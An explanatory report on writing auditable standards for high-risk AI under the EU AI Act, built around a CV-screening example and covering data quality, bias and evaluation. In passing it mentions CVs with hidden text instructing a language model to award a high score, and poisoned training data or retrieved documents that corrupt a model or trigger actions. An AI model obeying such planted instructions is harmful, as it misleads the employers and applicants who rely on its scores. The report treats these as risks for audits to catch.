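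The German research organisation Fraunhofer has written an AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire about a single AI system. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor collects evidence on each criterion and uses it to argue that the system meets that criterion. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) applies the catalogue to facial emotion recognition software from RIOT, an art installation in which the viewer's expression changes the plot of a film.

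In an earlier attempt, Autischer and colleagues could only list the software's faults, because nobody was developing it any longer. This time they rebuilt the model so that they could repair it. They found that its data contained too little information on race and age to assess fairness, so they switched to datasets that had it. Technical tests then revealed problems with documentation, test procedures and consistency of performance. The improved model was more accurate and met the criteria for reliability and fairness. They ran out of time to assess the other four dimensions, although some carried as much risk.

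The catalogue clearly helped them find faults they might have missed if they had only read the documentation. The team that repaired the model also judged it, so we don't know whether another assessor would have passed it. A company that sold such a system as high-risk AI in the EU could not use the catalogue to avoid assessment by a notified body, because the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification.

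### Prescriptive and outcome-based requirements

The CV requirement in the table is prescriptive because it specifies the test and the pass mark. An outcome-based requirement states the result and lets the vendor or auditor choose how to demonstrate it. An example is "No suitable applicant shall lose a place on the shortlist because of a file format."

Prescriptive requirements make results comparable. If three vendors report 0.5, 1.1 and 1.8 per cent on the same test, the supermarket chain can rank them. A small vendor also knows what it has to do without hiring a consultant to interpret the standard. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend common metrics where they exist, because auditors otherwise test similar claims with different measures, conditions and pass marks. New York City took this approach when it prescribed a bias metric for hiring tools.

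But such requirements go out of date. The one in the table does not cover video applications, or a CV with hidden text that instructs a language model to award a high score. Standards bodies cannot revise their texts as fast as software changes. ISO/IEC 42007, for example, was proposed in 2024 and is due in late 2027. A fixed test is also easy to game. A vendor that knows the auditor will scan at 200 dots per inch can tune its software to that resolution and ignore the blurrier scans that applicants send.

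An outcome-based requirement would cover video applications and hidden text from the day they appeared, and it can also suit very different systems. Owotogbe and colleagues reject a single fixed procedure for robustness audits because the claim, the system, the evidence and the auditor's access all vary. They want tests and thresholds to fit each field of use. An error rate of 2 per cent may be tolerable in CV screening if a recruiter rereads the rejected CVs, but it would be alarming in software that detects pedestrians.

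An audit requirement fails when auditors do not agree on what evidence is adequate. Verma and colleagues describe explainability, for example, as a key principle of the AI Act, but point out that the Act gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving it in an audit. Each auditor then has to decide what explanation is sufficient, and a client can choose the auditor who is easiest to satisfy.

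A standard can combine the two. For the CV-screening software, it could fix the claim, the measure and the threshold, while the scheme owner keeps the list of formats up to date and provides fresh CVs for every audit. The vendor could not tune its software to CVs it had never seen, and the scheme owner could add a new format without a new edition of the standard. However, someone would have to pay for the test material, and results from different years would be harder to compare.

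### Who sets the threshold

A test can show that 2 per cent of CVs switch between shortlisted and rejected when the applicant scans them, but not whether that is acceptable, given that each may belong to someone who loses the chance of a job. Nor can it show whether the minimum ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates should be 80 or 95 per cent. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves such choices to the vendor. A harmonised standard could settle them for everyone. Under the Commission's checklist, its writers should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is a reason to set a number. But they should also avoid interpreting the law, and setting a number for acceptable inequality arguably interprets it.

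While the Act was still a proposal, Galvagna (2023) objected in *Inclusive AI governance* that EU policymakers appeared to rely on technical standards for detailed guidance on fundamental rights, although standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. In answers to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that fundamental rights might appear to be a new challenge for product safety legislation.

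Engineers on a committee are well placed to choose a scan resolution, but a legislature or a regulator should decide how much unequal treatment an employer may tolerate, because that is a political and legal question. Where neither has decided, the certificate could at least state the threshold and who chose it.

### The dispute over closed committees

In practice, standards committees make some of these choices, and in July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how they work. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group complained that standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the texts, do not publish minutes, and do not represent interests in a balanced way. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the clients of any consultants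 among them.

The two sides disagree about the makeup of JTC 21, the European AI committee. Euronews (2025) reported the group's count of 143 members, of whom 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent civil society. The European Commission cites a questionnaire by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half. Outsiders cannot check either figure, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login and the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert.

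In a statement attached to the Commission's February 2026 reply, CEN and CENELEC said that under their rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. They added that anyone can comment on a finished draft through the national members during the public enquiry, and that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers.

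The European Commission largely defended them. It said that disclosing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests, and that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. It also noted that it funds groups representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental interests.

Access to the finished texts is a separate problem, because the members of CEN and CENELEC sell them. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them once their references are in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since October 2026. It does not cover drafts, or ISO/IEC 42001, which has no such reference. In an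 April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their texts before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the bodies to be more open, which the European Ombudsman published on 27 November. Her suggestions are not binding, and the Commission regards the bodies' rules of procedure as a matter for the bodies themselves. For now, a job applicant who wants to know why a harmonised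 standard allows an error rate of 2 per cent rather than 1 per cent can obtain the standard but not the minutes of the meeting where that rate was chosen.

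## Setting requirements for data quality

The CV-screening software learned to score applicants from past applications, so its faults may start in the data. A standard has to cover three kinds of dataset: training data, which the model learns from; validation data, which the vendor uses to choose between versions of the model and adjust its settings; and test data, which the vendor uses to measure how well the finished version works. If the training data contain few Polish CVs, the software will probably score Polish applicants badly, and nobody will notice if the test data contain few as well. This can happen when a vendor cuts all three datasets from one collection, because a gap in the collection carries over into both the training data and the test data.

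A data quality requirement needs the same parts as the earlier requirement for file formats, including a measure, a threshold and minimum evidence. It must also specify the dataset and when the auditor measures it, because cleaning the data changes the result.

### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

The main international documents on data quality for machine learning are the five parts of ISO/IEC 5259. Part 1 contains the overview, terms and examples that link the other parts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a catalogue entry for its European version. Part 2 covers measures that an auditor can use to quantify a dataset's quality.

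Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality and improving it continually. According to CEN-CENELEC's entry for this part, it offers a reference process that organisations can tailor, but defines no detailed process, methods or metrics. An audit against Part 3 therefore has the same weakness as one against ISO/IEC 42001, because it can show that the vendor manages its data without showing how good the data are.

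Part 4 describes processes for training and evaluation data in organisations of any type or size. According to CEN-CENELEC's entry for it, this includes guidance on labelling. In the CV-screening case, each past application might be labelled with whether a recruiter shortlisted the applicant. These labels can match the recruiters' files perfectly and still be poor training data, because if recruiters marked down career breaks, the model will learn to do the same. A requirement for accurate labels should therefore state whether "accurate" means that a label matches the recruiter's decision or the applicant's suitability.

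Part 5, which ISO and IEC published in February 2025, is for boards and senior managers. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes it as a framework for overseeing data quality across the organisation and assigning responsibility for that quality. An auditor could use it to ask who at the vendor can stop a release because the data are bad.

### What Part 2 measures

Part 2 extends older standards that were not specific to machine learning. One is ISO/IEC 25024, *Systems and software engineering* (2015), which provides measures for the characteristics in an earlier data quality model, ISO/IEC 25012. The final draft of Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), names 23 characteristics. Nine are not in the earlier model, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. The table explains the most important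 of the 23 in plain words.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example from the CV data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values match the true values they stand for | An applicant with six years' driving experience has "6" in that field |
| Completeness | Every expected value and record is present | No application lacks the driving experience field |
| Consistency | Values do not contradict one another | Nobody has driven lorries for longer than they have held a licence |
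| Currentness | Data are the right age for their use | Applications date from after the last change in licence rules |
| Balance | Categories have suitable shares of the data | Rejected applicants are not vastly outnumbered by shortlisted ones, or the reverse |
| Representativeness | The dataset reflects the population of interest | Polish CVs have the same share as among the chain's real applicants |
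| Relevance | Data suit the task | Applications for office jobs are absent |
| Diversity | Data vary enough | CVs come in many layouts and from many regions |
| Traceability | Someone can follow a value back to its origin | A log links each field to the original CV |

Some of the other 14, such as availability, portability and recoverability, depend on the computer system that holds the data. Confidentiality has no entry.

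Data quality characteristics can conflict. If a tenth of the chain's applicants write in Polish, a representative dataset of 10,000 applications has 1,000 Polish CVs, while one balanced by language has 5,000. No dataset can meet both requirements, but a standard could require balance in the training data, so that the model learns from enough Polish CVs, and representativeness in the test data, so that the overall result applies to the chain's real applicants.

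Part 2 also defines terms for things that a requirement has to specify. The "target data" are the raw or processed data whose quality is measured. The "target population" is the population the project draws conclusions about. A data quality requirement describes the data and sets numerical or qualitative acceptance criteria for a particular use. An auditor should first ask for the data quality report, which gives the requirements, the chosen characteristics and measures, the results, and whether the data passed.

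Under Part 2, the organisation chooses the characteristics and measures that suit its purpose, so two vendors can both use it and publish reports with nothing in common. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that Part 2 became a European standard without changes in May 2025. This gives it no special force under the AI Act, because its reference has not been published in the Official Journal.

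### Formulas and their traps

ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, has published a set of 18 data quality metrics with formulas and examples. Five of the formulas in ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) are simple enough to write in words, where N is the number of records and K the number of required fields:

Field completeness = records with a value in the field / N

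Dataset completeness = values present in required fields / (N × K)

Accuracy rate = values that match the true value / values checked

Mean absolute error = sum of |recorded value − true value| / values checked

Redundancy = (N − number of unique records) / N

ETSI's examples show how much the results depend on details that the formulas leave open. One is a pump log with five records, each with five required fields. Three of the 25 values are missing, so dataset completeness is 88 per cent. But the missing values are in three different records, so only two of the five records are complete. If the analysis can use only complete records, the relevant figure is 40 per cent.

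In another example, an auditor weighs ten products and compares the results with the weights in a shop's database. Six match, so the accuracy rate is 60 per cent. The mean absolute error is 0.14 kg. If the requirement allowed errors of up to 0.25 kg, eight would match and the accuracy rate would be 80 per cent. A third example is a contact list of five records with three different email addresses. Its redundancy is 40 per cent if records with the same email address count as duplicates, but 20 per cent if their telephone numbers must match too.

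ETSI also measures a temperature sensor's stability by dividing the standard deviation of five readings by their mean. It reports a standard deviation of 0.75 °C, but the two common formulas give 0.63 °C (dividing the sum of squared deviations by five) and 0.71 °C (dividing it by four). A standard should therefore state the formula in full and include a sample dataset with the correct answer, so that auditors can check their software before using it on a client's data.

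Some measures also take more work than others. A program can check completeness in seconds by counting blank fields, but checking accuracy requires a reference to compare the data against. In ETSI's example, the reference was a calibrated scale. For the CV data, someone would have to call former employers, and some would not answer. A vendor that chooses its own measures therefore has reason to prefer completeness.

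ETSI tried its metrics on industrial sensor data and on demographic data. It concluded that assessing data quality effectively depends heavily on the application domain and on metadata, which describes how the data was collected and what its fields mean. It recommends developing standard test methods and formulas so that software can verify data quality reproducibly.

### When an overall figure hides a group

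Suppose the vendor's training data consist of 10,000 applications, and 150 of them have no value for driving experience. Field completeness is

(10,000 − 150) / 10,000 = 98.5 per cent

and the dataset passes a threshold of 98 per cent. However, all 150 belong to the 1,000 applicants who wrote in Polish, because the software that extracts the data misread a date format. For them, completeness is

(1,000 − 150) / 1,000 = 85 per cent

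and for everyone else it is 100 per cent. If the model treats a blank as no experience, it will learn from these records that Polish applicants are less experienced than they are.

Whether an auditor catches this depends on the wording of the requirement. The table assumes ten required fields, with the other nine complete.

| Wording | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least 98 per cent of all required values shall be present | 99.85 per cent | Pass |
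| At least 98 per cent of records shall have a value for driving experience | 98.5 per cent | Pass |
| In each language, at least 98 per cent of records shall have a value for driving experience | 85 per cent in Polish | Fail |
| Completeness of driving experience shall not differ between languages by more than 2 percentage points | 15 points | Fail |

The fourth wording is not enough by itself, since a dataset with 40 per cent of its values missing in both languages would pass. The third is the one to use, but it still has three loopholes.

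The vendor could delete the 150 records. Completeness would rise to 100 per cent in both languages, but Polish applications would fall from 1,000 to 850, and their share of the data from 10 to 8.6 per cent. The vendor could also fill each blank with the average driving experience of all applicants, which would make the data complete but partly wrong. A requirement can prevent both by having the auditor measure completeness before anyone deletes or fills in records, and by making the vendor log any changes it makes afterwards.

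The choice of groups is the other weak point. If Polish applicants include as many men as women, a comparison by sex would show the same completeness for both and not reveal the fault. The standard or the scheme owner should therefore name the groups, and the vendor should add any that its own risk assessment identifies. In a group of 20, a single blank lowers completeness to 95 per cent, so for very small groups it makes more sense for the auditor to look at each missing value than to apply a percentage.

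For the same reason, an auditor who cannot check all the records should draw a separate sample for each group. A random sample of 200 applications would include only about 20 in Polish, of which about three would lack the field.

All this assumes that the dataset identifies the groups. The emotion recognition data that Autischer and colleagues started with did not identify them adequately, and the law limits how far a vendor can fill such gaps.

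### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets the rules on data for high-risk AI systems. James Davenport, who leads the JTC 21 working group drafting the European standards for Article 10, quotes its paragraphs in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025).

Paragraph 2 requires the provider to govern its training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This governance must cover design choices, the data's origin and collection, preparation such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data represent. The provider must also assess whether it has enough suitable data, look for and take measures against biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. The paragraph singles out cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs,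 as would happen if the CV-screening vendor retrained its model on shortlists that the software had produced.

Paragraph 3 requires the datasets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, "free of errors" and complete for the system's purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used. This suggests measuring completeness separately for each group. A vendor whose customers have Polish applicants would find it hard to defend 85 per cent completeness for that group. But the paragraph sets no threshold, so two auditors could disagree about whether 96 per cent is enough.

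It also allows datasets to meet the requirements in combination. The vendor could raise completeness for Polish applications to 98 per cent by adding 6,500 complete ones without repairing the 150 faulty ones, so an auditor should check what happened to the original records.

Paragraph 4 adds that the data must reflect the place and circumstances in which people will use the system. Applications from Britain might therefore be poor data for a system that screens drivers in Poland. For systems that do not involve training a model, paragraph 6 limits these duties to the test data.

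Paragraph 5, as Davenport quoted it in June 2025, addressed the missing information about groups by allowing providers to process specially protected personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It also had to keep other parties from accessing the protected data, and to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period ended, whichever came first.

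These safeguards protect applicants but make an audit harder to repeat. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would exclude an independent auditor. After the data is deleted, a second auditor would also have only the vendor's records of the bias test and no data to rerun it on.

In 2025, Davenport's group was not writing a standard for paragraph 5. He explains in his slides that the paragraph gives a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and that the committee had no earlier work to build on and lacked specific knowledge. He also asks how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

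### The European drafts on datasets and bias

JTC 21 has two projects for the rest of Article 10. One is prEN 18284, *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. It will contain metrics and a method for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct training, validation and test data are, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. A June 2025 outline in Davenport's slides covers a dataset's life from planning and collection through labelling and release to maintenance and retirement. It has separate clauses on poisoned data, which an attacker has altered to corrupt the model, and on keeping test data independent of training data in meaning as well as wording. The draft was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

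The bias standard, prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, is further along. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the European Commission requested it to support the Act's rules on data, JTC 21 circulated a working draft in March 2026, and the European Trade Union Confederation's proposals on that draft included more guidance on reducing bias. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft opened for public comment in October 2026. A German edition followed in November.

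It covers bias that comes from an algorithm's design as well as from data. Napolitano cites recruitment as an area where biased outcomes matter. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator each found that Facebook's algorithm delivered job adverts in a discriminatory way. Checking a training dataset for blank fields would probably not reveal this kind of fault.

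The scope should also worry anyone who relies on the finished standard. It covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", according to DIN's project page for the draft, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The phrase "in the context of the AI Act" follows, so a company's specification cannot override the law. But where the law sets no figure, a vendor that accepts a shortlisting ratio of 80 per cent could say that 82 per cent is not unwanted. Napolitano expects the standards' interpretation of fairness to shape what compliance means in practice. In June 2025, Davenport was still asking for help with the clause on measures of bias.

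Critics may have less time than usual to change the text. If CEN and CENELEC apply their shortened procedure from October 2025 to this draft, comments from the enquiry can't be addressed until the next version.

Until these standards are ready, companies can use two European documents. CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) maps the regulations and standards that bear on data for AI. The other document, a European version of ISO/IEC TS 12791, describes techniques for treating unwanted bias in systems that sort or score things, such as the CV-screening software. *Standardised bias?*, an article in a policy journal, points out that neither document is a full standard.

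### Comparison with ISO/IEC 42001

The five data controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 cover data for developing and improving AI systems, data acquisition, data quality, data provenance (where the data came from and what happened to them) and data preparation. Article 10(2) covers much the same subjects, but under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor sets its own requirements for data quality and shows that its data meet them. If the vendor had required 98 per cent of all records to be free of faults, the dataset with the 150 faulty applications would pass, and the auditor could object only if that criterion conflicted with the vendor's own policy or risk assessment.

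Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to examine its data for bias and consider the groups the system will be used on, even if the vendor's own risk assessment rates the danger as low. The vendor cannot exclude a duty by giving reasons in a statement of applicability, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows. However, the Act is vaguer about measurement, and a vendor with a precise ISO/IEC 42001 procedure may have better evidence than one that has only promised its data are "sufficiently representative".

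The dataset draft could supply what both lack if it specifies the measures and the groups. If it specifies only the measures, results will be comparable, but each vendor will still choose its own pass mark. In the meantime, a vendor can take its measures from Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259, report them for each group, and use the same report for its ISO/IEC 42001 audit and its technical documentation under the Act.

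### Large pretrained models

The rules so far suit a vendor with 10,000 applications in a database, but many products now rely on a large language model that another company trained on text from the web. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) argues that organisations developed data governance for stable records, each with a known owner, storage location and lifespan. It distinguishes seven states of information in newer systems: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. According to the paper, the classical approach governs only collected information, although each change of state raises new questions about accuracy and provenance.

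Some of the formulas do not make sense for web text. Completeness compares the values present with the values expected, but nobody can list the fields that a billion web pages should contain. Representativeness requires a target population, and a general-purpose model does not have just one.

Random sampling can miss many rare errors in a very large dataset. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 random pages out of a billion and finds no leaked medical records. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 page in 1,000 contains one (3 divided by the sample size), but that could still be almost a million pages. To lower the limit to 1,000 pages, the auditor would have to check about 3 million. Software can search all the pages, but only for patterns that someone has described. A requirement for web-scale data should therefore name the content to search for, the tool and its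 error rate, because no one could verify that the data is "free of errors".

The CV-screening vendor would have a more basic problem, because it would never see the pretraining data. It could measure only the applications it used to adapt the model and to test the result. Article 10 applies to systems that use techniques involving training, but the paragraphs Davenport quotes do not cover how a vendor can show the quality of data that another company holds. Under a workable standard, the model's developer would state where the data came from, how it filtered them and which searches it ran, while the vendor would identify the exact version of the model and test it on applications from every relevant group. If nobody independent had examined the pretraining data, the auditor should state that in its conclusion.

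Synthetic data, which a program generates in imitation of real data, can make a dataset look better than it is. If the vendor generates 8,000 more Polish applications from its 1,000 real ones, it will have 9,000 to match the 9,000 others. If none of the new ones has a blank, completeness for Polish applications will rise from 85 to 98.3 per cent. But the 9,000 Polish applications will still reflect the experience of only 1,000 people, and the generator may have copied the misread dates. The accuracy formula can't be used to detect those errors in synthetic records, because it compares a recorded value with a true one, and an invented applicant has no true driving experience. Part 2's draft defines fidelity, the degree to which a simulation reproduces the real thing, and lists similarity among its characteristics. A standard should require the vendor to report real and synthetic records separately,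 meet the minimum sample size with real records alone, and use real records for the final test.

Other products look up documents while they are running. The CV-screening software might fetch the chain's current job description and the latest licence rules before it scores an applicant. These documents are data that affect the result, but they are not in any training, validation or test dataset, and they may change daily. A wrong figure in a job description could cause the software to reject qualified drivers an hour after an audit. Darapaneni and colleagues describe how such failures spread between layers of a system, as when a poisoned document causes the system to take an action.

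A percentage measured once is of little use for a collection like this. The requirement can instead cover how documents are added. It could specify who may add a document, which checks come first and how old a document may be, and require the software to log which version of the collection it used for each score. An auditor could then reconstruct a disputed decision, but the collection would still need later checks because it changes over time.

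### New work in SC 42

SC 42 has begun to fill some of these gaps. The business plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists an overview of data profiles and guidance on the quality of generated output among its new areas of work. A data profile is usually a structured summary of a dataset's contents, such as its fields, the range of their values and how many values are missing. If developers all used the same format, a vendor could compare two datasets, or two suppliers, without access to the records. The profile would need to give figures for each group, or it would hide the 150 missing values just as the overall percentage did.

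ISO/IEC 25590, *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, was in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Output quality matters to a data standard because one system's output is often another's input. If a language model summarises each CV for the scoring model, an error in the summary becomes an error in the scoring model's input data. As guidance, the document will not set requirements that an auditor can apply directly, so a scheme owner would have to turn its advice into measures and thresholds.

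ISO/IEC TS 26320, on building and maintaining collections of text for language systems, is at an earlier stage and was listed as a preliminary work item in October 2025 (ISO, 2025). SC 42's data working group also planned to take up the management of context for AI agents (the information they work from) within 12 months and data provenance within 36 months. The vendor's duties under Article 10 begin in December 2027, probably before an international standard specifies how to document where a pretrained model's data came from.

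## Setting requirements for evaluation methods

Good data do not guarantee good decisions, so someone also has to test the finished CV-screening software. One possible requirement is: "The software shall make the wrong shortlisting decision for at most 5 per cent of applicants." Before anyone runs a test against it, the standard or scheme has to fix seven things:

- the version and configuration of the software
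- the population of cases
- the metric
- the number of cases
- the grader, meaning the person or program that decides which decisions were wrong
- the decision rule, which turns the result into a pass or a fail
- the record that the tester must keep.

If the standard leaves part of the evaluation method unspecified, a vendor can choose that part after seeing the results, and two honest testers can make different choices.

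### What the ISO/IEC documents provide

ISO/IEC 25059 helps evaluators choose which property to test. It is a quality model, a structured list of properties, that adapts the general software model in ISO/IEC 25010 to AI. Its properties include robustness, transparency, user controllability and intervenability, which is an operator's ability to step in and prevent harm (ISO/IEC, 2023). The model also allows for machine learning systems often being wrong in some circumstances, so evaluators need to measure how often this happens. A second edition has reached the final draft stage, according to arc42, a reference site on software quality.

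A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), gives advice on evaluating each property in the model. For functional correctness (whether the system gives the right results), it lists seven techniques, including expert panels, simulation and field trials. Another of the seven, metamorphic testing, is useful when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks whether it does. The file-format requirement discussed earlier works like this, because a CV should fall on the same side of the cut-off whether it is a Word file or a scan, whatever its correct score is. TS 25058 contains no exact measurements or thresholds, on the grounds that they vary from system to system. A planned second edition, *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*,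 will add a set of quality measures.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), covers how to organise tests by applying the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI. Testers must follow that series' rules on test processes and documentation, and they choose their tests according to risk. Tests usually run from small units of code to acceptance of the whole system. TS 42119-2 adds two levels: data quality testing, which examines the data behind a model, and model testing, which examines the model before developers connect it to other components. An auditor still needs the later levels, which test the model together with components such as the PDF converter. Other parts of the 42119 series cover verification and validation, red teaming, and AI that generates text. ISO/IEC JTC 1's 2025 plan placed a part on systems that keep learning in service at least five years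 away.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 is the most useful on calculation. It covers classification, or sorting items into categories such as "shortlist" and "reject". India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). Under TS 4213, the test data must not overlap with the training data, and competing models must be tested on the same data. Nobody may use information from the test data to adjust a model's settings, or modify the test environment during the assessment. The successor to TS 4213, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), became a registered draft in May 2026. Its wider scope better suits the CV-screening software, which ranks applicants by score as well as sorting them.

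The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, which the AI Standards Hub dates to 2023, gives a methodology for using formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network behaves as required.

A scheme owner who used all these documents would still have to choose a sample size and a decision rule. TS 4213 requires testers to take account of the number and distribution of test cases when making performance claims, but it does not set a minimum number or a rule for passing.

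### NIST's guidance on language models

More specific guidance exists for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. In January 2026, the American standards institute NIST released a first draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). The voluntary guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until 31 March. In one response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University drew on research into the reliability of AI agents to argue that accuracy alone is not enough.

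In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft of NIST AI 800-2 in a guide for third-party evaluators. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers how to draw out a model's capabilities in more detail than the NIST draft. It does not cover red teaming or tests of AI agents. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an auditor cannot take a decision rule from it.

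In August, NIST published another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A supermarket chain could use it to design a test around its own vacancies. But if every customer designs its own test, the vendor will have many results that can't be compared.

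### Writing the test specification

For software built on a language model, the specification should name the model, the provider, the instructions given to the model and any settings that affect its output, such as how much reasoning it does before it answers. The software's version number is not enough, because the vendor may buy access to the model from a cloud provider, and the International Network notes that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one provider may accept shorter texts than another, so that the software loses the last page of a long CV.

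The specification also has to state whether the test measures the best the system can do or what customers get. Much of the International Network's guide concerns capability elicitation, in which evaluators try different instructions and settings to bring out a model's abilities. There is good reason to do this when testing whether a model could help criminals, because criminals will experiment too. But if an auditor certifying the CV-screening software keeps improving the instructions until the software passes, the result doesn't describe the version customers can buy.

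If the vendor does adjust the software, it needs separate data for that. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. With that split, a final test of 2,000 CVs would need a collection of about 6,700 to 10,000. The Network adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. An auditor who draws fresh CVs for the final test does not need the vendor's collection.

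Removing identical records is not enough to keep training and test data apart. TS 4213 gives the example of a program that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person appear in both sets, the program can recognise the voice instead of classifying the accent. Some people apply to the supermarket chain every year with slightly different CVs, so the specification should exclude from the test data anyone who has an application in the training data.

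The metric needs equal care. If only 5 per cent of applicants are suitable, software that rejects everyone is wrong about only 5 per cent of them and meets the requirement. Separate minimums for recall and precision would prevent this. Recall is the share of suitable applicants who are shortlisted, and precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable. In the International Network's hiring example, a business that wants to avoid missing strong candidates favours recall, while one that wants to filter out underqualified candidates favours precision. Suitable applicants would presumably favour recall even when the business, which is the vendor's customer, favours precision.

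A requirement for accuracy must specify the formula. An annex to TS 4213 gives the example of a classifier that sorts 4,964 items into three categories and puts 85.92 per cent of them in the right one. The annex also calculates accuracy for each category separately, counting items the classifier correctly leaves out as well as those it correctly includes, and averages the three figures to get 90.61 per cent. The classifier would therefore fail a requirement of "at least 90 per cent accuracy" under the first formula and pass it under the second. Neither figure is impressive, since a program that always chose the largest category, which contains 4,305 of the items, would be right 86.7 per cent of the time. In the smallest category, the classifier finds only 29 per cent of the items.

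The grader also makes mistakes, and testing more cases does not remove them. Imagine that the software's true error rate is 4 per cent, and that an automated grader catches 80 per cent of the errors but also marks 3 per cent of the correct decisions as wrong. The measured error rate will be about

0.80 × 4 + 0.03 × 96 = 6.1 per cent

and the software will probably fail even if the tester uses a million CVs. A lenient grader that misses 40 per cent of the errors, and never marks a correct decision as wrong, would turn a true error rate of 8 per cent into a passing 4.8 per cent. The International Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. A standard could go further and set the size of that sample and the largest error it allows. For CVs, the human judges could be experienced recruiters who do not see the software's scores, although recruiters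 disagree with one another as well.

Finally, the records must be detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct the test. The International Network recommends keeping the full logs of both the model and any automated grader, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. TS 4213's own list includes the source and composition of the training and test data and the reliability of the answers treated as correct. Most of that list is only recommended, so anyone designing an audit scheme who wants these records has to make them mandatory.

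### Sample size and the decision rule

A test of 400 CVs that finds 16 wrong decisions gives an error rate of 4 per cent. The true rate, which the tester would get from an unlimited number of similar CVs, may be higher or lower. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 tests. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages:

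(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.04 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 6.4 per cent.

The software passes if the rule is that the observed rate must not exceed 5 per cent, but fails if the upper limit of the interval must be below 5 per cent. With 80 errors in 2,000 CVs, the observed rate is still 4 per cent, but the interval narrows to between about 3.2 and 4.95 per cent, so the software passes both rules. With one more error, it would fail the stricter rule.

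The table gives the chance of passing for software with three different true error rates.

| True error rate | Observed rate, 400 CVs | Upper limit, 400 CVs | Observed rate, 2,000 CVs | Upper limit, 2,000 CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | over 99% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
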